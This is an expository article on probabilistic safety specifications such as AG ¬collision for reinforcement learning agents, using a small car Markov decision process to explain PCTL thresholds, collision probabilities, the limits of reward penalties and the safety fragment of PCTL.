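# Safety specifications such as AG ¬collision for reinforcement learning agents, and how they bound risk

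## Agents, models and the probability of a collision

A safety specification for a learning agent is a requirement precise enough for a computer to check. It has two parts. The first is a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds now, later, always or never. For example, AG ¬collision means "on every path, at every step, no collision", where ¬ means "not". The second is the lowest acceptable probability that the agent satisfies the formula, which is needed because an agent acting in an uncertain world can seldom rule out a collision. A program called a probabilistic model checker computes the actual probability from a mathematical model of the agent's surroundings, and the engineer can compare it with the lowest acceptable one.

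The agents are trained by *reinforcement learning*. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many trials, it shifts its behaviour towards actions that bring more total reward. It does not need to be told which action was right or how the environment works. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the agent learns its task by interacting with an unknown environment. The trained agent is usually a neural network that turns a description of the current state into an action. Working out how often such an agent will crash in the long run requires a model, because watching it drive for a week may not be enough to tell.

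### A car with two decisions

The standard model is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), which operations researchers developed in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, and the probability of reaching each next state when the agent takes an available action in the current state. It is named after the mathematician Andrey Markov because it assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. An MDP for reinforcement learning also includes rewards, but verification does not need them, as Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*.

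The running example is a small MDP with invented probabilities. A car drives towards its destination with another vehicle on the road. It is either *far* from that vehicle or *near* it, and the trip ends in *collision* or *arrived*. The car starts in *far*.

| State | Action | Next states |
|---|---|---|
| far | slow | far 0.5, near 0.1, arrived 0.4 |
| far | fast | near 0.4, arrived 0.6 |
| near | brake | far 0.95, collision 0.05 |
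| near | keep | arrived 0.8, collision 0.2 |

Once the car reaches the collision or arrived state, it stays there with probability 1. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the open-source model checker Storm, treats a finished board game the same way, as a state that leads only back to itself. This makes every run infinitely long, so "at every step" still has a meaning after the trip ends.

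The car model leaves out nearly everything about driving, and every modeller has to choose what to omit. For the children's game in their tutorial, Volk and colleagues track the fruit left on the trees and the position of a raven, but not the number of players, which doesn't affect who wins. Even so, the full game has around 22,500 states, compared with 90 for a reduced version with two kinds of fruit. Industrial models can be far larger. In *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of applications, Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025) mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol that used Markov chains with more than 10 billion states.

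With that many states, listing the bad ones by hand in every requirement would be tedious, so requirements use *labels* instead. A label is a yes-or-no fact about a state, such as "collision"; logicians call it an atomic proposition. In the car model, only one state has the label "collision". A finer model might have hundreds, one for each speed and lane, and AG ¬collision would cover them all unchanged.

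### Policies, chains and paths

A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The simplest kind depends only on the current state and always picks the same action in it. The car has two possible actions in far and two in near, so there are four such policies: slow+brake, fast+brake, slow+keep and fast+keep. Policies may also use memory or chance. For example, the car could brake the first time it comes near and keep its speed after that, or it could choose by tossing a coin.

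Fixing a policy reduces the MDP to an *induced Markov chain*, in which each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state. Under slow+brake, for instance, the rows for "fast" and "keep" are removed from the table. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper that checks policies for maintaining a network of bridges, the induced chain fully characterises a policy's observable behaviour: the states it visits, the transitions it takes and the probabilities of all outcomes. Two policies that choose the same actions therefore get the same result when checked, even if one is a neural network with a million weights and the other is a simple written rule.

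A *path* is an infinite sequence of states in which each state can follow the one before it with positive probability. Under slow+brake, one path is far, near, far, arrived, and then arrived forever. The probability that a run begins with far, near, far, arrived is the product of the transition probabilities, 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.038. The shortest route to a collision is far, near, collision, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005.

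The probability of a collision under slow+brake includes every path that ends in a collision, so it is not just 0.005. There are infinitely many such paths, because the car may stay far for any number of steps before it comes near, and it may brake, fall back and come near again any number of times.

The chain is small enough to add them up directly. From far, "slow" leads to near with probability 0.1 and to arrived with probability 0.4; otherwise the car stays in far and the step repeats. The car therefore comes near before it arrives with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The probability that it comes near and collides on this first approach is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. The probability that it comes near, brakes successfully and returns to far, where the process starts over, is 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. The total probability of a collision is 0.01 × (1 + 0.19 + 0.19² + …) = 0.01/0.81, or about 0.0123.

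### Two equations for each policy

There is a shorter way to the same number, and it also works for chains where no one could sort the paths by hand. Write p(far) for the probability of ever colliding when the car is in far, and p(near) for the same probability in near. In each state, the probability of an eventual collision is the average of the probabilities in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each of them is. A car in collision has collided, so its value is 1. A car in arrived never will, so its value is 0. For slow+brake this gives

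p(far) = 0.5 × p(far) + 0.1 × p(near) + 0.4 × 0

p(near) = 0.95 × p(far) + 0.05 × 1

The first equation simplifies to p(far) = 0.2 × p(near). Substituting this into the second gives p(near) = 0.19 × p(near) + 0.05, so p(near) = 0.05/0.81 = 0.0617 and p(far) = 0.0123, as before.

The averaging rule does not by itself give arrived the value 0. Arrived leads only to itself, so the rule gives p(arrived) = p(arrived), which any number satisfies. The method in the lecture slides of Pranger (2025), *Probabilistic Model Checking*, therefore first finds all states from which the bad event is unreachable and sets their probabilities to 0, then solves the linear equations for the rest.

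Choosing "fast" instead of "slow" changes the first equation to p(far) = 0.4 × p(near). With "brake", this gives p(near) = 0.38 × p(near) + 0.05, so p(near) = 0.05/0.62 ≈ 0.0806 and p(far) ≈ 0.0323. With "keep", the car never falls back from near to far, so p(near) is 0.2, and p(far) is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 with "slow" and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 with "fast".

| Policy | Collision probability from far | Collision probability from near |
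|---|---|---|
| slow+brake | 0.0123 | 0.0617 |
| fast+brake | 0.0323 | 0.0806 |
| slow+keep | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| fast+keep | 0.08 | 0.2 |

Braking has an immediate collision probability of 0.05, but every policy that brakes has a value above 0.05 in near, because a car that brakes successfully may come near again. How often it does so depends on its speed in far, so the two braking policies have different values in near even though they take the same action there. With these numbers, braking when near reduces the risk of collision more than driving slowly when far, so fast+brake is safer than slow+keep.

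Policies that use neither memory nor randomness are enough to attain both the lowest and the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state, as Gross and Pranger both note. If the car uses memory or tosses coins, its collision probability therefore still lies within the range of the four policies. For example, a car that always drives slowly, brakes on its first approach and keeps its speed from then on collides with probability 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.04) = 0.0176. The lowest collision probability that any agent can achieve in this model is 0.0123, however long it trains.

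Probabilistic model checking does the same calculation on a larger scale. The user supplies the property and the model, which is often written in a special language such as PRISM. The model checker builds the chain and computes the probability, either by solving the equations or by value iteration, which approximates the solution in successive steps.

The obvious alternative is to estimate the probability by letting the agent drive in a simulator and counting the collisions. Gross stresses that Storm instead computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error. The difference matters most when collisions are rare. Under slow+brake, a hundred simulated trips will pass without a collision about 29 per cent of the time, and a tester who sees this may well conclude that the car is perfectly safe. Ten thousand trips would reduce the standard error to roughly 0.0011, which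 is still nearly a tenth of the collision probability. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe *statistical model checking*, which gives approximate results from simulation with statistical guarantees. It works particularly well for Markov chains over a limited number of steps.

### Why a collision penalty sets no limit

Designers of learning agents usually discourage collisions by subtracting points from the reward. In the car example, the size of this penalty determines which policy the agent learns. Suppose the agent loses 1 point per step, since time is valuable, and some larger number of points for a collision, and learns to lose as few points as possible on average. From far, an average trip takes 2.72 steps under slow+brake, 2.26 under fast+brake, 2.2 under slow+keep and 1.4 under fast+keep. If the collision penalty is below about 18 points, fast+keep loses the fewest points, and the car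 collides on 8 per cent of its trips. Between 18 and 23 points, fast+brake loses the fewest, and above 23, slow+brake does.

A penalty of 30 therefore produces the safest policy. If the owner is in more of a hurry and deducts 2 points per step, the switching points double to about 36 and 46, and a penalty of 30 produces fast+keep instead. The collision probability rises from 0.0123 to 0.08, although the penalty is unchanged.

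A penalty of 1,000 would have worked in this model. But how large the penalty must be depends on everything else in the reward and in the environment, and finding that out here required the table of collision probabilities, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary. A large penalty also cannot show that a requirement is impossible to meet. If the owner insists on at most 1 collision in 100 trips, no policy in this model complies. Training would still produce slow+brake, and nothing in the reward would indicate that it fails the requirement.

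Gross writes that a penalty only trades collisions off against progress and cannot enforce a bound on their probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that loses 100 points for a collision. The agent may still choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere, if the penalty is on the wrong scale, or if its estimates of future reward are poor in unfamiliar states. A more refined method penalises the agent only for the amount by which its expected cost exceeds a budget. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on learning under constraints, such methods also often need large or problem-dependent coefficients. With a smooth penalty, such as a squared one, they typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the coefficient grows without limit. These are reasons to state the limit separately from the reward, in a language designed for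 specifying such limits.

### Where the logics came from

That language is older than its use with learning agents. In *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, Clarke and Emerson (1981) wanted to automatically derive the part of a concurrent program that coordinates its processes from a specification. Their logic, *computation tree logic* (CTL), has formulas about all or some of the paths that lead from a state. CAV's *In Memoriam* for Emerson describes it as an alternative to the linear-time logic that Amir Pnueli had proposed several years earlier, whose formulas concern a single path. The 1981 paper also contained an algorithm to check a finite-state program against a formula, and they already had an experimental version running on a computer at Harvard. Joseph Sifakis developed model checking independently in France. In *Model Checking*,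 the lecture for their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis highlight the benefit of counterexamples, which the checker produces when a property fails to show an execution that violates it.

CTL has no probabilities, so a single colliding path, however improbable, makes AG ¬collision false. In 1994 Hansson and Jonsson published *probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) for Markov chains. PCTL replaces "on all paths" and "on some path" with a condition on the probability of the paths in question. Bianco and de Alfaro extended it to MDPs a year later. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list the performance and reliability of computer networks among the motives for this work.

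The link with learning agents came later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) wrote its specifications in the part of linear temporal logic that expresses safety requirements, and put a component in front of the agent that offers it only safe actions. In the same year, Zhou and Li used PCTL in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) for agents that learn by watching an expert. They placed the model checker inside the learning procedure, so that counterexamples guide the search for a policy that is safe and still performs well. By 2026 the policy did not have to come from training. Gross has a large language model write the weights of a small neural network directly, and Storm then computes the probability that the resulting policy satisfies its PCTL requirement.

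## What AG ¬collision says once outcomes are uncertain

Only one state has the label *collision*, so ¬collision is true in the other three (far, near and arrived). G ¬collision holds on a path if ¬collision is true in every state along it. AG ¬collision holds in a state if G ¬collision holds on all paths that start there.

CTL therefore has *state formulas*, such as AG ¬collision, which are true or false in a state, and *path formulas*, such as G ¬collision, which are true or false on a path. In *PCTL Expressiveness*, a university lecture comparing CTL and PCTL, Katoen (2011) builds all path formulas from two operators. X a means that a is true in the next state. The formula a U b, read "a until b", means that b is true at some step and a is true at every step before it. The other operators are abbreviations. F a, "eventually a", stands for true U a, and G a, "always a", stands for ¬F ¬a,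 since a is always true exactly when ¬a never is.

In CTL, every path operator must come directly after A or its counterpart E, which means "on some path". A and E are linked by negation. If not every path avoids a collision, then some path contains one, so ¬AG ¬collision and EF collision are the same requirement.

### True or false, with nothing in between

In the car model, AG ¬collision is true in arrived and false everywhere else. From near, either action can cause a collision in the next step. From far, neither action can cause one that soon, but both can lead to near. The paths of an MDP include every action the car could choose, so a single action that can lead to a collision is enough to make the formula false.

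Fixing a policy removes some of the paths, but in this model each of the four induced chains still contains the path far, near, collision. AG ¬collision is therefore false in far under both slow+brake and fast+keep, so it gives no basis for choosing between them, even though a car that follows fast+keep collides more than six times as often.

If the brakes always worked, "brake" would lead from near to far with probability 1. AG ¬collision would still be false in far for the MDP, because the car could choose "keep", but it would be true for the chain that slow+brake induces. The literal reading is therefore useful where an agent can rule out the bad event completely. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) give examples of both situations in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In their highway model, a car has to keep 20 metres from other vehicles, and they allow no risk of breaking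 this rule. In their frozen lake, every move has a 0.05 probability of slipping in an unintended direction. They note that complete safety is impossible there, so they limit the risk of a fall to 0.075.

### Attaching a probability to the formula

Rieder and colleagues state their safety properties in CTL, such as "collisions are never allowed", and then compute the probability of satisfying them. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024), a paper about testing trained agents, does the same and gives the definition used below. A *safety objective* is a pair ⟨φ, δ⟩, where φ is a safety property and δ is a threshold between 0 and 1. A policy satisfies the objective from a state s within n steps if, in the Markov chain the policy induces, the probability of satisfying φ from s within n steps is at least δ. The horizon n may be infinite.

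Taken word for word, this definition combines things that do not fit together. AG ¬collision is a state formula, and a state formula has no probability. In far it is simply false, and no threshold can change that. What does have a probability is the set of paths on which G ¬collision holds. The sensible reading is to drop the outer A and measure that set:

⟨AG ¬collision, 0.99⟩ means P≥0.99[G ¬collision].

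The formula on the right is in PCTL. It is true in a state if the paths from that state that never reach a collision have a total probability of at least 0.99. Katoen notes in *Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic* that P replaces A, and that a formula is still either true or false in a state.

The thresholds in both papers support this reading. Pranger and colleagues require a drone to avoid buildings and stay within its area with a probability of at least 0.95. If φ could only be true or false in a state, a threshold of 0.95 would have the same effect as 0.5 or 1. Rieder and colleagues define the risk in a state as the lowest probability of ¬φ that any policy can achieve. If φ is literally AG ¬collision, then ¬φ is EF collision, which is true in the state far under every policy, so the risk there would be 1. The definition makes sense only if ¬φ means that the path violates G ¬collision,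 in which case the risk in far is 0.0123.

Every path either contains a collision or does not, so the probabilities of F collision and G ¬collision add up to 1. The same objective can therefore be written as P≤0.01[F collision]. Engineers tend to think in this form, which limits the probability of an accident.

An objective is incomplete without a starting state, because the same policy can satisfy it from one state and fail it from another. With a threshold of 0.95 and an infinite horizon, all of the car's four policies except fast+keep satisfy the objective from far. None of them satisfies it from near, where even slow+brake avoids a collision with a probability of only 0.9383.

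Whether a policy meets a threshold also depends on the horizon. Slow+brake has a 0.9908 probability of avoiding a collision within four steps and 0.9897 within five. It therefore meets a threshold of 0.99 over four steps, but misses it over five steps and over an infinite horizon.

A policy can satisfy the objective and still crash if the threshold is below 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports no collisions in 10,000 simulations of an agent with a guaranteed safety of 0.9999, but warns that collisions may occur in a longer test.

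### One policy or all of them

Pranger and colleagues' definition concerns a single policy, but they also compute the highest and lowest probability of satisfying φ over all policies that use neither memory nor chance. From far, these are 0.9877 and 0.92. If the lowest probability reaches the threshold, every such policy satisfies the objective, and if the highest falls short, none does. The answer depends on what the agent has learned only for thresholds between 0.92 and 0.9877.

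PCTL formulas can also be evaluated directly on an MDP, where the result may differ from that for the agent's own chain. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, write their safety requirement as P≤λ[F unsafe], where λ is the highest acceptable probability of reaching a state labelled "unsafe". On an MDP, they require the bound to hold under every possible policy. P≤0.05[F collision] is therefore false in the state far for the car's MDP, because fast+keep has a collision probability of 0.08. The same formula is true for the chain that fast+brake induces, because the probability there is 0.0323.

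Negation also works differently in an MDP, for the same reason. In a Markov chain, if P≤0.05[F collision] is false, then P>0.05[F collision] must be true. In the MDP, both are false in the state far, because some policies collide with a probability above 0.05 and others with a probability below it. If the bound fails, at least one policy exceeds it, but the policy the agent uses may still satisfy it.

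Even for a single policy, showing a violation takes more than it did in CTL, where one colliding path refutes AG ¬collision. One such path may not refute P≤0.01[F collision], because its probability may be well below 0.01. Zhou and Li therefore define a counterexample as a set of finite paths that end in the bad event and whose probabilities add up to more than the bound. For slow+brake, the most probable colliding path has probability 0.005, and the next, on which the car stays in far for an extra step, has probability 0.0025. The five most probable colliding paths total 0.00985, and the sixth brings the total to 0.01016, so the smallest counterexample has six paths.

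### Why a threshold of 1 restores the original formula

In every Markov chain, a state satisfies the CTL formula AG ¬collision if and only if it satisfies the probabilistic translation with a threshold of exactly 1, P≥1[G ¬collision]. Katoen proves the equivalent statement about F and E and derives this one from it, but it can also be proved directly.

If AG ¬collision is true in a state s, then G ¬collision holds on every path from s. The set of all these paths has probability 1, so P≥1[G ¬collision] is also true in s.

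Now suppose that AG ¬collision is false in s. Then some path from s reaches a collision after finitely many steps. Each of these steps has a positive probability, so the product of their probabilities is also positive. Every path that begins with these steps violates G ¬collision, so the probability of a violation is at least this product, and P≥1[G ¬collision] is false.

Under slow+brake, the beginning far, near, collision alone shows that the probability of G ¬collision from far is at most 0.995.

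The proof uses the fact that each transition has a positive probability, but not how large that probability is. If the brakes failed once in a million times instead of once in twenty, AG ¬collision would still be false. When the threshold is 1, the result depends only on which transitions exist, but at any lower threshold it also depends on their probabilities.

Some published objectives do use a threshold of 1. Pranger and colleagues use δ = 1 in two experiments, one with an agent that has to cross a grid without touching lava and one with an agent that has to avoid trees and poles in the Atari game *Skiing*. In the lava experiment, which has an infinite horizon, this objective amounts to checking AG ¬lava on the chain that the agent's policy induces.

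### A safe path that never happens

Replacing every A with P≥1 and every E with P>0 does not preserve the meaning of EG. Consider a car that collides with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise keeps driving. EG ¬collision is true because there is a path on which the car drives forever without colliding. The probability of driving for 10 steps without a collision is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. For 100 steps it is less than 0.00003, and it approaches 0 as the number of steps grows. The collision-free path therefore has probability 0, so P>0[G ¬collision] is false.

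The proof for AG relied on the fact that a finite beginning of a path is enough to establish a violation, since nothing that happens after a collision can undo it. However long the car has driven safely, it may still collide at the next step, so no finite beginning can establish that a path stays safe forever.

Small risks add up in the same way in more realistic models. *Probabilistic Safety Verification for an Autonomous Ground Vehicle* (Proma, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) models a warehouse vehicle that patrols between rooms. In its illustrative model, the vehicle has a probability of 0.01 of failing in the next step when there is no door to pass and no obstacle, human or other robot. A vehicle with this risk at every step would get through 100 steps without failing about 37 per cent of the time, and over an infinite horizon it would eventually fail with probability 1. It would still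 be true that the vehicle could run forever without failing, but this is useless for showing that it is safe.

Conversely, an AF formula can be false even when the event it requires has probability 1. Under slow+brake, the trip ends with probability 1, in arrived or in collision. Yet AF(arrived ∨ collision), where ∨ means "or", is false in far, because the car might stay in far forever, though this path also has probability 0. In a finite chain, CTL can still express indirectly that the trip ends with probability 1, by requiring that on every path an end state remains reachable until the car reaches one.

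When a chain can have infinitely many states, no CTL formula can express that it almost surely reaches a given state. Katoen shows this with an infinite chain whose transition probabilities depend on a number p. If p is at most ½, the chain reaches a certain state with probability 1 from everywhere, and if p is larger, it may never get there. The same transitions exist for p = ¼ and p = ¾, so every CTL formula gives the same result for both. This doesn't affect AG ¬collision, since the proof above works for infinite chains too.

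### When the formula contains a second A

AG ¬collision has only one A, so it is clear which one to drop. The choice is harder when a formula has more than one. Suppose the owner wants the car to fall back as soon as it comes near another vehicle. In CTL, this is AG(near → AX far), where → means "if … then". The formula requires that whenever the car is near, it is far in the next state on every path. To give this formula a probability, someone has to decide what to do with the second A.

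One option is to drop both path quantifiers, which leaves the path formula G(near → X far). P[G(near → X far)] is the probability that every approach is followed by a return to far. Under slow+brake, only a collision violates the formula, so this probability is 0.9877.

The other option is to drop only the outer A and replace the inner one with P≥1. P[G(near → P≥1[X far])] is the probability that the car never enters a near state in which a return to far is less than certain. The brakes can always fail, so P≥1[X far] is false in near, and any path that visits near violates the formula even if the brakes work. The car comes near before arriving with probability 0.2, so the result is 0.8.

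With a threshold of 0.95, slow+brake therefore passes under one reading and fails under the other. Relaxing the inner bound to P≥0.9[X far] makes the condition true in near, because braking succeeds with probability 0.95. Then no state violates it, so the probability is 1.

| Formula | Probability from far under slow+brake |
|---|---|
| P[G(near → X far)] | 0.9877 |
| P[G(near → P≥1[X far])] | 0.8 |
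| P[G(near → P≥0.9[X far])] | 1 |

The first formula counts runs on which something goes wrong. The other two count runs on which the car enters a state where the risk of something going wrong is too high. The owner may want either, but the first is the natural choice for the total risk of an accident. It lies outside PCTL, which requires a P directly before every path operator. It is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which has no A or E. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) notes that probabilistic model checkers can also handle LTL.

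The first two formulas again agree at an outer threshold of 1, because a violation has positive probability if the car can reach a near state from which it might not return to far. The choice between them matters only if the owner accepts some risk. The experiments by Pranger and colleagues and by Rieder and colleagues mostly require a condition on the current state to hold at every step, so the choice has little effect on them. One experiment, for example, limits how far a taxiing aircraft may stray from the centreline. For a nested requirement, writing the PCTL or LTL formula explicitly is safer than giving a CTL formula and a threshold.

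### The same requirement in other notations

Many papers write □ and ◇ for G and F, and ∀ and ∃ for A and E. If c means "collision", □¬c is G ¬collision. If T is the set of states to avoid, ◇T is F collision. Neither formula contains a probability, so papers have to state any limit on the probability separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, for instance, suggests limiting the probability of a collision with other cars to 0.5 per cent, which is P≤0.005[F collision].

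Some formulas return a number. Proma and colleagues require the warehouse vehicle to keep a minimum distance from static objects at all times. To find the probability of hitting one, they write P=?[F "collision_static"]. The question mark replaces the bound, so the model checker returns the probability for the engineer to judge. Zhou and Li define this value as the sum of the probabilities of all finite paths that end when they first satisfy the condition, so that no collision is counted twice. They compare it with an upper bound p*, in one example over 64 steps.

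| Notation | Source | Equivalent for collisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀□a | Katoen | AG ¬collision, with ¬collision for a | true or false |
| P=1(□a) | Katoen | P≥1[G ¬collision] | true or false |
| ⟨φ, δ⟩ | Pranger and colleagues | P≥δ[G ¬collision] | true or false, for one policy |
| P≤λ[F unsafe] | Ji and Filieri | P≤λ[F collision] | true or false, for all policies of an MDP |
| P≤p*[ψ], with ψ limited to 64 steps | Zhou and Li | P≤p*[F collision] within 64 steps | true or false, for one policy |
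| P=?[F "collision_static"] | Proma and colleagues | P=?[F collision], for static obstacles only | a probability |

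## Which requirements belong to the safety fragment

In a safety objective ⟨φ, δ⟩, the formula φ must be a *safety property*, which means that every path that violates φ has a *finite witness*. A finite witness is a finite beginning of the path that guarantees a violation however the path continues. For example, the sequence far, near, collision is a finite witness for a violation of G ¬collision. The requirement that the car eventually arrives has no finite witnesses, so it is not a safety property. A car that has not arrived after a thousand steps may still arrive on the next one.

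A requirement is a safety property if every violation has a finite witness, which is a finite sequence of steps after which the violation is final. The distinction between safety and *liveness* goes back to Leslie Lamport, who in 1977 described safety as nothing bad ever happening and liveness as something good eventually happening. These descriptions can mislead. For example, answering an emergency call is something good, but the requirement to answer it within three steps is a safety property, because after three steps without an answer the violation is final.

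Alpern and Schneider made this idea precise for single runs. *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) extended it to the tree of all possible runs, which formulas with A, E or P describe.

### A witness made of several paths

Refuting a threshold below 1 may take several colliding paths, so Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, define safety for a whole Markov chain. They unfold the chain into an infinite tree rooted at the starting state, where each branch leads to a possible next state and is labeled with its probability. A property is a set of such trees. It is a safety property if every tree outside the set has a finite-depth beginning that cannot be extended to a tree in the set.

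For P≥0.99[G ¬collision], the permitted risk is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. A witness is a finite set of finite colliding paths whose combined probability exceeds 0.01, which is the kind of counterexample that Zhou and Li use. For slow+brake, the six most probable colliding paths form such a set.

Every chain that violates the requirement has such a witness. Suppose a chain's total collision probability r exceeds the permitted risk. The probability of a collision within n steps grows with n and approaches r, so it exceeds the permitted risk at some finite n. Katoen and colleagues prove more generally that a property is a safety property if and only if all its counterexamples are finite.

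Finite witnesses can still be too large to read. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, describe a chain that repeats a loop, with a small probability on each round of leaving it for a bad state. If that probability is 0.01, refuting the claim that the total risk is at most 0.5 takes 69 paths, which differ only in the number of rounds. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) also reports that many paths in a counterexample have very low probability and are so similar that they add little information.

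### The grammar of safe PCTL

The *safety fragment* is the part of PCTL whose grammar admits only safety properties. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give it in two lines:

Φ ::= a | ¬a | true | false | Φ ∧ Φ | Φ ∨ Φ | P≥q[φ]

φ ::= X Φ | Φ W Φ

In this grammar, a is any label, ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars separate the permitted forms. The first line defines state formulas and the second defines path formulas. W is the "weak until" operator. Φ₁ W Φ₂ holds on a path if Φ₁ U Φ₂ holds or if Φ₁ holds at every step. Unlike U, W does not require Φ₂ to ever become true.

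The grammar omits G because G Φ can be written as Φ W false. Since "false" never becomes true, this formula holds only if Φ holds forever. To build P≥0.99[G ¬collision], we start with the negated label ¬collision, use the grammar's second line to form ¬collision W false, and use the first line to put P≥0.99 in front.

The grammar leaves out U and allows ¬ only in front of a label. Without the second restriction, the grammar would admit ¬P≥0.99[G ¬collision], which requires the car to collide with a probability above 0.01. The car could still meet this requirement later, however long it has driven safely, so no finite witness can refute the requirement. The grammar can still express implications between labels, because zone → ¬speeding means the same as ¬zone ∨ ¬speeding.

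The fragment also excludes upper bounds on the probability of an accident, but P≤0.01[F collision] can be rewritten as P≥0.99[G ¬collision]. Katoen and colleagues have an extra rule for such cases, which admits P≤q[Φ₁ U Φ₂] if the negations of Φ₁ and Φ₂ are in the fragment. The rule saves some rewriting but adds no new requirements. Φ₁ U Φ₂ fails on a path if Φ₂ never becomes true or if Φ₁ fails before Φ₂ becomes true. The formula ¬Φ₂ W (¬Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂) expresses this condition, so requiring it with a probability of at least 1 − q gives the same bound.

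Katoen and colleagues prove that every formula in their grammar is a safety property, and that every safety property expressible in PCTL without strict bounds (< and >) has an equivalent formula in the grammar. Engineers can therefore keep to the grammar without losing any safety requirement that this version of PCTL can express, and they can check whether a formula belongs to the grammar from its form alone. There was no comparable grammar for liveness. Deciding whether an until formula is live can depend on whether some chain satisfies another formula, and in 2014 Katoen and colleagues knew of no algorithm to decide this for all of PCTL.

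The fragment is older than its use for learning agents. Baier, Katoen and two co-authors used the same rules in 2005 to compare the behaviour of Markov chains. Chadha and Viswanathan defined a safety fragment for MDPs, in which a formula must hold under every policy. They built it from upper bounds and allowed both P≤p and P<p, so their definition differs from the 2005 one on strict bounds.

### Why "more than 0.9" does not qualify

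In one example state, the car has a 0.05 probability of crashing at each step and a 0.45 probability of reaching safety, and otherwise stays where it is. The probability of a crash is 0.05 within one step, 0.075 within two and 0.0875 within three. Within n steps it is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5ⁿ), which approaches 0.1 but never reaches it. The car therefore avoids a crash with probability exactly 0.9.

In this state, the probability of never colliding is exactly 0.9, so P≥0.9[G ¬collision] is true and P>0.9[G ¬collision] is false. No finite set of paths can show that the strict requirement is false, because the colliding paths in any such set have a joint probability below 0.1. After ten steps, for example, the collision probability is about 0.0999. If the car were certain to be safe from then on, its total risk would stay below 0.1 and the strict requirement would hold. Every finite beginning of the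 tree is therefore compatible with the strict requirement, although the whole tree violates it.

The running example contains the same situation. Slow+keep has a total risk of exactly 0.04, which it reaches only in the limit because the car may stay far for any number of steps. "More than 0.96" is therefore false, but no finite witness shows this. Under fast+keep, the single path far, near, collision already has the total risk of 0.08, so it is a finite witness against "more than 0.92". But a safety property needs a finite witness for every violation, so the slow+keep chain is enough to show that the strict bound is not a safety property.

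The formula P>0[G ¬collision], which requires a positive probability of never colliding, is an extreme case. A car that collides with probability 0.1 at every step violates it, but only in the limit, since the probability of no collision is still positive after any finite number of steps. Katoen and colleagues classify this formula as neither safety nor liveness.

In practice, the choice between > and ≥ matters only if the probability equals the threshold exactly. An owner who wants a probability above 0.9 can require at least 0.9001. Strict bounds also cause no problem over a finite horizon. For a requirement about the first 30 steps, the first 30 levels of the tree determine the exact probability, so a strict bound has finite witnesses.

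### Classifying requirements

| Requirement | Formula | Safety property? |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | P≥0.99[G ¬collision] | yes |
| No unsafe position within 30 steps | P≥0.99[G≤30 ¬unsafe] | yes, after adding a step counter |
| A speed limit in a marked zone | P≥0.99[G(¬zone ∨ ¬speeding)] | yes |
| No entry until cleared | P≥0.99[¬inside W cleared] | yes |
| An answer to every request within 3 steps | P≥0.99[G(request → F≤3 answer)] | yes, after adding a waiting-time counter |
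| Seldom a state with a risky next step | P≥0.9[G P≥0.99[X ¬collision]] | yes |
| Reaching the goal | P≥0.9[F arrived] | no, liveness |
| Recharging again and again | P≥0.9[G F charging] | no, liveness |
| No collision until the goal is reached | P≥0.9[¬collision U arrived] | no, neither |

The entry rule shows why the fragment includes W. If clearance never comes, a car that waits outside forever has not broken the rule, and ¬inside W cleared is true. With U in place of W, the car would violate the requirement because someone else never cleared it to enter.

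The two formulas with a number after ≤ are safety properties, but the grammar has no operators with step limits. Nesting 30 next-operators doesn't help, because each would need its own P and its own threshold, but the requirement limits the total risk over all 30 steps. The construction at the end of this section solves this by adding a counter to the state.

The nested formula limits the probability that the car reaches a state where the risk of colliding in the next step is above 0.01. Under slow+brake this risk is 0.05 in near and 0 in far, so a path violates the inner requirement as soon as it visits near. The car visits near with probability 0.2, which is more than the permitted 0.1, so the formula is false. A small tree is enough as a witness. It contains the path prefixes (far, near) and (far, far, near), which have a combined probability of 0.15, and the transition from near to collision,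 whose probability of 0.05 exceeds 0.01. The colliding paths in this tree have a combined probability of only 0.0075, so one could not detect the violation from their total alone. Chadha and Viswanathan show that tree-like counterexamples suffice for their safety fragment as long as it has no strict bounds. Finding a policy that satisfies a nested formula is harder. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Ohlmann and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for memoryless policies that may randomize.

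Reaching the goal is a liveness property, although in the car model it has the same probability as avoiding a collision. Under slow+brake both have probability 0.9877, so "at least 0.99" is false for both. Six paths are enough to prove this for the collision requirement. They are not enough for arrival, because the definition of safety covers every conceivable continuation, including one in which the damaged car is towed to its destination. Refuting the arrival requirement also depends on knowing from the model that the car can never leave the collision state.

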